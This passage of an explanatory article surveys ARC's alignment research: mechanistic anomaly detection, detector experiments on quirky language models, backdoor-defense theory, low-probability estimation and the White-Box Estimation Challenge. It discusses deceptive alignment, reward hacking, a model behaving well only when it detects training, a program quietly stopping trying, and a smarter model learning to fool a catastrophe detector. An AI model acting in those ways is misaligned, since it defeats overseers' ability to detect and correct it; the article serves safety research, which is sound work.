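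The variant fails when the thief also tampers with cameras. An honest AI then has to defend each camera, and deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras showing the truth and others showing a fake, so the method would flag the honest AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. He also found no concrete account of how heuristic arguments would help to delete part of an AI's reasons. Trying every subset of actions would also be slow, since 30 actions have more than a billion subsets, but he expected an efficient search to avoid this.

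He expected good surprises to cause false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish situations. Without a working algorithm, they can't settle the disagreement.

The method assumes that if every small explanation of the behavior on D also covers x\*, the model has no information that anything is odd about x\*. One could test this by looking for cases where a model clearly distinguishes two mechanisms and no heuristic argument does. Even perfect detection of new causes may not show whether the outcome is what people want. If a fraudster forged papers transferring ownership of the diamond and left it in the vault, the camera would show it for the normal reason, but its owner would still have lost it. Adding the ownership register as another sensor would cover this case, but someone would have to think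 of adding it.

### Experiments on "quirky" language models

Christiano suggested testing detectors on behavior that can have two different causes in existing models. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model can't answer it correctly, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer. A detector given many examples of the first cause should flag cases of the second.

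Johnston and colleagues built artificial cases of this kind. They trained two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They were then tested on hard questions with twelve other names of each type, so a detector could not succeed by recognizing a familiar name or question. An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding names improved detection on only one set of questions and often made it much worse on the others.

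The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are results for four of the ten sets of questions, giving the average over all detectors and the best score:

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
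| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores on other questions don't show a weakness in the detectors, because Llama had failed to learn the difference between Alice and Bob there. The population questions were flawed because the correct answer was always "true" for the easy ones and never for the hard ones, an extreme shift that the researchers didn't intend. Detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where they did little better than chance on average even though both models had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

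Among detectors trained only on trusted data, the best averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Also using unlabeled test cases raised the best averages to 0.936 and 0.791. The second approach suits a developer who can collect examples of bad behavior and improve the detector over time, but it is less useful to someone who has to catch a disaster the first time.

None of these detectors uses a heuristic argument, so the experiments don't test Neyman's own method. Most look for outliers in the activations, the approach Neyman argued against. Others estimate how much changing parts of the model's activations would change its answer, which partly reflects his point that some directions matter more than others. These influence-based detectors did worse overall, but they sometimes beat chance where activation-based ones did not, and the reverse was much rarer. Simply combining the two kinds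 of data didn't improve the results. The results do suggest that ordinary outlier detection isn't yet reliable enough to make Neyman's method unnecessary.

### What ARC proved about backdoors

ARC's main theoretical result on detection concerns backdoors, which are modifications that make a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a test in 2022 because any method that distinguishes causes should detect them. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) added a safety motive. Current training methods improve average performance but guarantee little about the worst case, so a model that can tell when it is in training might behave well only then. ARC's post with the same title cautioned that what the results imply for AI alignment depends on how strong the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment is.

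*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a function that outputs 0 or 1. The attacker then receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on almost no other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger must be random and chosen after the original function, because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical.

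With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always succeed if the altered share of inputs is small enough. The more flexible the kind of function, the smaller that share has to be. The defender's strategy resembles Neyman's "explain, predict, compare", but the defender learns from examples instead of using a mechanistic explanation. The defender uses a few random examples to predict what the original function would output on the input in question, repeats this with fresh examples, and compares the majority prediction with the actual output.

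The results are different when computing time is realistically limited. Any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples has an efficient defender, and some classes that can't be learned efficiently have one too. But under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender works for all logic circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble the altered circuit so thoroughly that reading it doesn't help. The result for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, is more encouraging. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender needs only as long as it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree.

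The circuit result rules out a universal detector that receives only the finished model. It leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces anything as opaque as deliberate scrambling does, and whether a detector could use information from the training process.

### ARC's position since 2025

In 2025, Neyman proposed using anomaly detection in training as well as for raising alarms. In *ARC progress update*, he described a plan in which a "catastrophe detector", perhaps built from several AI systems, checks a model's outputs while developers train the model to avoid catastrophic ones. A model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, so in a footnote he proposed explaining why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, then training the model to get that verdict for the usual reason. He acknowledged that he was leaving many details unexplained.

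In 2026, Mike Winer, another ARC researcher, was blunter in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives his personal view. It lists mechanistic anomaly detection as the only optional ingredient in ARC's plan. He wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He couldn't begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold. He still thought that, if it worked, it would fix both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later.

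*MAD Agenda*, written outside ARC, calls the problem important and possibly tractable, and proposes mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that he still expects mechanistic explanations to help developers train models on the causes of what they observe. He said ARC had spent little time on this recently because he thinks the main bottleneck will be finding explanations at all.

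## Finding explanations and competing with random sampling

Christiano sees the bottleneck as the search for an explanation, which Neyman's talk took for granted. ARC wants an algorithm to find the explanation and write it in a formal language that the estimator can take as input. Neyman said the explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people.

ARC hopes to build the explanation while the network trains. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and ARC would update the explanation along the way to include each piece of structure as it forms. If this took as much computing as the training itself, a developer would need twice as much computing in total, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

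Winer gives a reason to look for an explanation while the model is still training. If an algorithm were hidden in a network's weights as thoroughly as in the scrambled circuits from ARC's backdoor work, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC hopes that an observer who watched the algorithm form could still describe it.

### What needs explaining

Matolcsi, whose 2025 series also criticized the detection step, expected the project to fail at this earlier stage. He worried most about empirical regularities, which are facts that a model learns from its data and that nothing inside the model explains. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training text. They appeared together because of American political history, which the network doesn't contain, so an explanation of the network has to accept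 the pairing as a brute fact. But if an explanation also accepts as a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, it won't reveal whether the model does so only to gain power.

ARC planned to use a scoring rule that rewarded explanations for covering what matters, and to run the search until it had used a fixed amount of computing, so that it wouldn't have to draw a line between the two kinds of fact. Matolcsi objected that nobody knew how to write such a rule. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not Newton's theory of gravity, which connects them. A rule that rewards deeper explanations would push the search to rediscover that theory. The search could then take far more computing than training did, and still reach its limit before it found anything relevant to deception.

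The obvious fix is to explain only as much as the model knows, but Matolcsi doubted that this phrase has a clear meaning, especially for the tiny networks ARC was studying, such as one trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. He also pointed out that a model's success can depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter or the contents of the internet.

Explanations that refer to goals can also fail to distinguish an honest AI from a deceptive one. People who know nothing about a shop's supply chain still expect to find food on its shelves, because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. An explanation of why the vault's cameras show a diamond will likewise need to refer to the AI's competence and goals. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that fakes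 the picture.

The plan also faces a practical obstacle, because AI companies often build a new product by further training an existing model, and ARC would not have observed the original training. Matolcsi believed ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan, and that it might have to ask a company to start training again from scratch.

Someone at ARC, speaking personally, replied under the article that the best case for the research was a more limited goal, a formal framework that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks and that would probably turn out to be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this would run into the problem of empirical regularities. After talking to others, the ARC member agreed that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic alignment application, because a model capable enough to be worrying will have learned from real-world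 data. The ARC member still expected the problem to become more concrete once heuristic arguments for formal tasks existed, but now favored working on both to some extent.

Another commenter was more hopeful, because ordinary training already makes these trade-offs. A model learns to memorize "Barack Obama" and to compress facts about falling fruit without anyone specifying when to do which, so a good scoring rule might do the same for explanations. The reply was that training only has to produce good predictions, whereas an explanation has to reveal scheming even when that doesn't improve any predictions.

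Winer has since proposed using samples to learn about the world, such as how often people ask for homework help, and analyzing only the model's response mechanistically. His reason is that training has optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world in that way. This helps with facts about the inputs, but it doesn't settle what to do about "Barack Obama", because that fact is stored in the weights, which ARC doesn't want to take on trust.

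### A goal that can be measured

In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete target of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. The average matters for safety because, if the catastrophe detector in Neyman's plan returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise, its average output is the probability of a catastrophe.

Neyman gave the example of a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only when three independent conditions are all true, each with probability one in a million. The probability that it returns 1 is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one such case by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, or about 32 years at a billion runs per second. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with around a million runs and multiply the results. But this estimate depends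 on the explanation being correct. If a single hidden cause made all three conditions true together, the real probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC's earlier work on low-probability estimation started from the same problem. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) used the example of a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A failure too rare to sample during training can become common when circumstances change. His team had experimented with small language models of one to four layers.

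The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this kind of advantage is available in general. For any network design there should be an estimator, and for any setting of the weights an explanation no longer than the weights themselves. Given the explanation, and for any number of samples N, the estimator must meet three requirements:

1. It takes about as long as running the network on N random inputs, or less.
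2. Its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error from averaging N random outputs, which is the variance of the output divided by N.
3. It is mechanistic.

The third requirement still has no formal definition. Neyman illustrated it with an estimator that initially puts the average at one half, on weak grounds, then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count the hundred known outputs as 1 and the other 900 as one half, for an estimate of 0.55. It may not extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to the rest unless the explanation provides a reason. Winer applies the same rule to every component of a network, and admits that his readers still won't fully understand the concept.

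Neyman argues that a method under this restriction could still keep up with sampling, because any gap between a simple estimate and the true value must have a source. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a logic circuit will output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because several gates share an input, the explanation can include that fact. If only the first ten input bits affect the output, the explanation can include that instead, and the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

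The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. With time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, the best estimate comes from assuming that the rest split evenly. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of that from 512 random samples, a modest gain compared with the example of the three conditions. Neyman expects large gains only where a network has a lot of structure, as trained networks do.

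The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. Neyman closed this loophole by dividing each input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to give the average output for a randomly chosen context. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far more than an explanation the size of the network could list. For the estimator to answer well, the explanation has to describe something about how the network works.

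Even then, the principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. In a second version, which Neyman called "train and explain", an algorithm can also find this explanation in parallel with training, under the same limits on time and memory. ARC needs this stronger version for its safety plan.

### Results on random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarizes a 2026 paper about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The researchers chose the weights at random and estimated the network's average output on random inputs without running it. Their algorithm is a refined form of cumulant propagation that tracks only the lowest-order correlations.

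For a network with n units per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new algorithm takes time at most proportional to n/ε². The algorithm's advantage therefore grows with the width of the network. This guarantee holds when the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough that ε² shrinks like 1/n² or a higher power of 1/n.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. It was more accurate than sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it often took longer to run, because they hadn't optimized the code for the hardware.

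The new algorithm's advantage over random sampling was even larger for rare outputs. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%.

ARC eventually wants to train models on mechanistic estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a rare and dangerous event, in which case the model doesn't learn to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate could include the event's probability from the start. As a first demonstration, the researchers trained one network to imitate another using only a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

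The algorithm gets worse as networks get deeper, and it depends on the weights being random. The second limit matters more for safety. A random network has learned nothing, so it contains no plan, date check or deception to find. In a trained network, particular correlations among many units can become important, and the algorithm would leave them out unless an explanation identified them.

ARC compares its strategy to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC also argues that trained networks keep much of their initial disorder. Researchers trying to interpret a trained network often trace a behavior part of the way and then reach a tangled part that nobody can analyze. Better methods for random networks might help them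 analyze it.

Progress on trained networks has been slight. In 2025, Neyman reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation wasn't expected to work even on these networks. ARC has also released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC replied that explaining the AlgZoo networks "would be a huge milestone for us". One commenter claimed to have computed the exact accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model from its weights. The evidence was an AI-written summary of private code, so others can't yet check the claim.

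### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on these methods. Contestants write a program that reads a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each unit. AIcrowd scores the squared error of the estimates for the last layer and rewards programs that use less arithmetic than the limit. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best programs to avoid sampling.

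| Round | Units per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | Cumulant propagation combined with learned networks |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | Still open |

In *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), AIcrowd announced $50,000 in prizes for the first full round, which quadrupled the networks' depth. This change favored sampling. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), skye_nygaard described an entry that ran every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs. skye_nygaard reported that it scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling. Such a method can be very accurate without explaining anything about a particular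 network.

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey of the entries compiled with the help of a language model, contestant jamesrahenry (2026) reports that one mechanistic entry had 77% less error than a standard version of cumulant propagation. Its error was still 7.94 times that of a carefully spaced set of inputs on the same networks. Its team did better with a hybrid that used a mechanistic analysis of the first nine layers to correct a sampled average, reducing the error by 17.6%.

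AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) confirmed that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be based on sampling. The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower to make mechanistic methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A win by a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would therefore be weaker evidence for ARC's approach than one in Phase 1 would have been.

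The Phase 1 outcome means that ARC's prediction about the best methods has failed so far at 32 layers, on networks without any learned structure. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good enough estimator exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Carefully spaced inputs are also harder to beat than the random ones in the principle. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC set aside a separate prize in each phase for the method that most improves understanding, and said it was less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling.

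### How likely is the program to succeed?

According to Winer, ARC needs not only estimators but also tools that detect structure as training adds it and turn it into useful advice. He wrote that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, and even less effort lately on what a model should be aligned to, which he considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

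Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 with a more favorable view. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Matolcsi was less sure, and cited the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. The conjecture is a simple statement about grids of +1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly believe, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and couldn't find one.

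Christiano's second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior it explains. Mathematicians discover patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand, so he hopes gradient descent, which discovers the behavior of neural networks, can also find explanations for it. He gives this less than a 50% chance. The mathematical record supports it only weakly, because some explanations came decades after the discovery, as with Chebyshev's observation about primes.

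Overall, Neyman gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the work is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

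These are personal judgments, and people who know the work well disagree. Matolcsi wrote that his ARC colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave them roughly zero. He still thought ARC might produce a useful technique along the way, and said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several networks doing different algorithmic tasks.

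Readers of Christiano's post were also divided. One called the focus on model internals the most tractable alignment strategy and argued that the field had been wrong to give up on fully understanding networks. Another was confident the plan would fail. A third worried that compact explanations of how AI systems think would help people build more capable ones.

One commenter asked what success would look like for a chess program, given that nobody could read the explanation. ARC answered that the explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games out. If the program stopped trying in certain positions, the predicted chance of winning would fall there, and developers could train against that, even though the explanation would never explicitly indicate that the program had stopped trying. In the same way, the estimated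 chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong should jump when a model begins trying to take over.

The most detailed objection was that alignment isn't a property of a model's computation, because the weights don't determine whether an action serves someone's intentions. That depends on what the person meant, what they knew and whom the action affects. Another commenter asked what ensures that a training target built from explanations keeps the meaning people intended, even if they can specify the desired property well. ARC replied that it is working first on precisely defined quantities and will move later to observable events that are still easy to define. For facts that nobody can define precisely, such as whether the diamond is really there, it hopes to refer to whatever normally causes the observations. ARC conceded that this is "far from a complete story".
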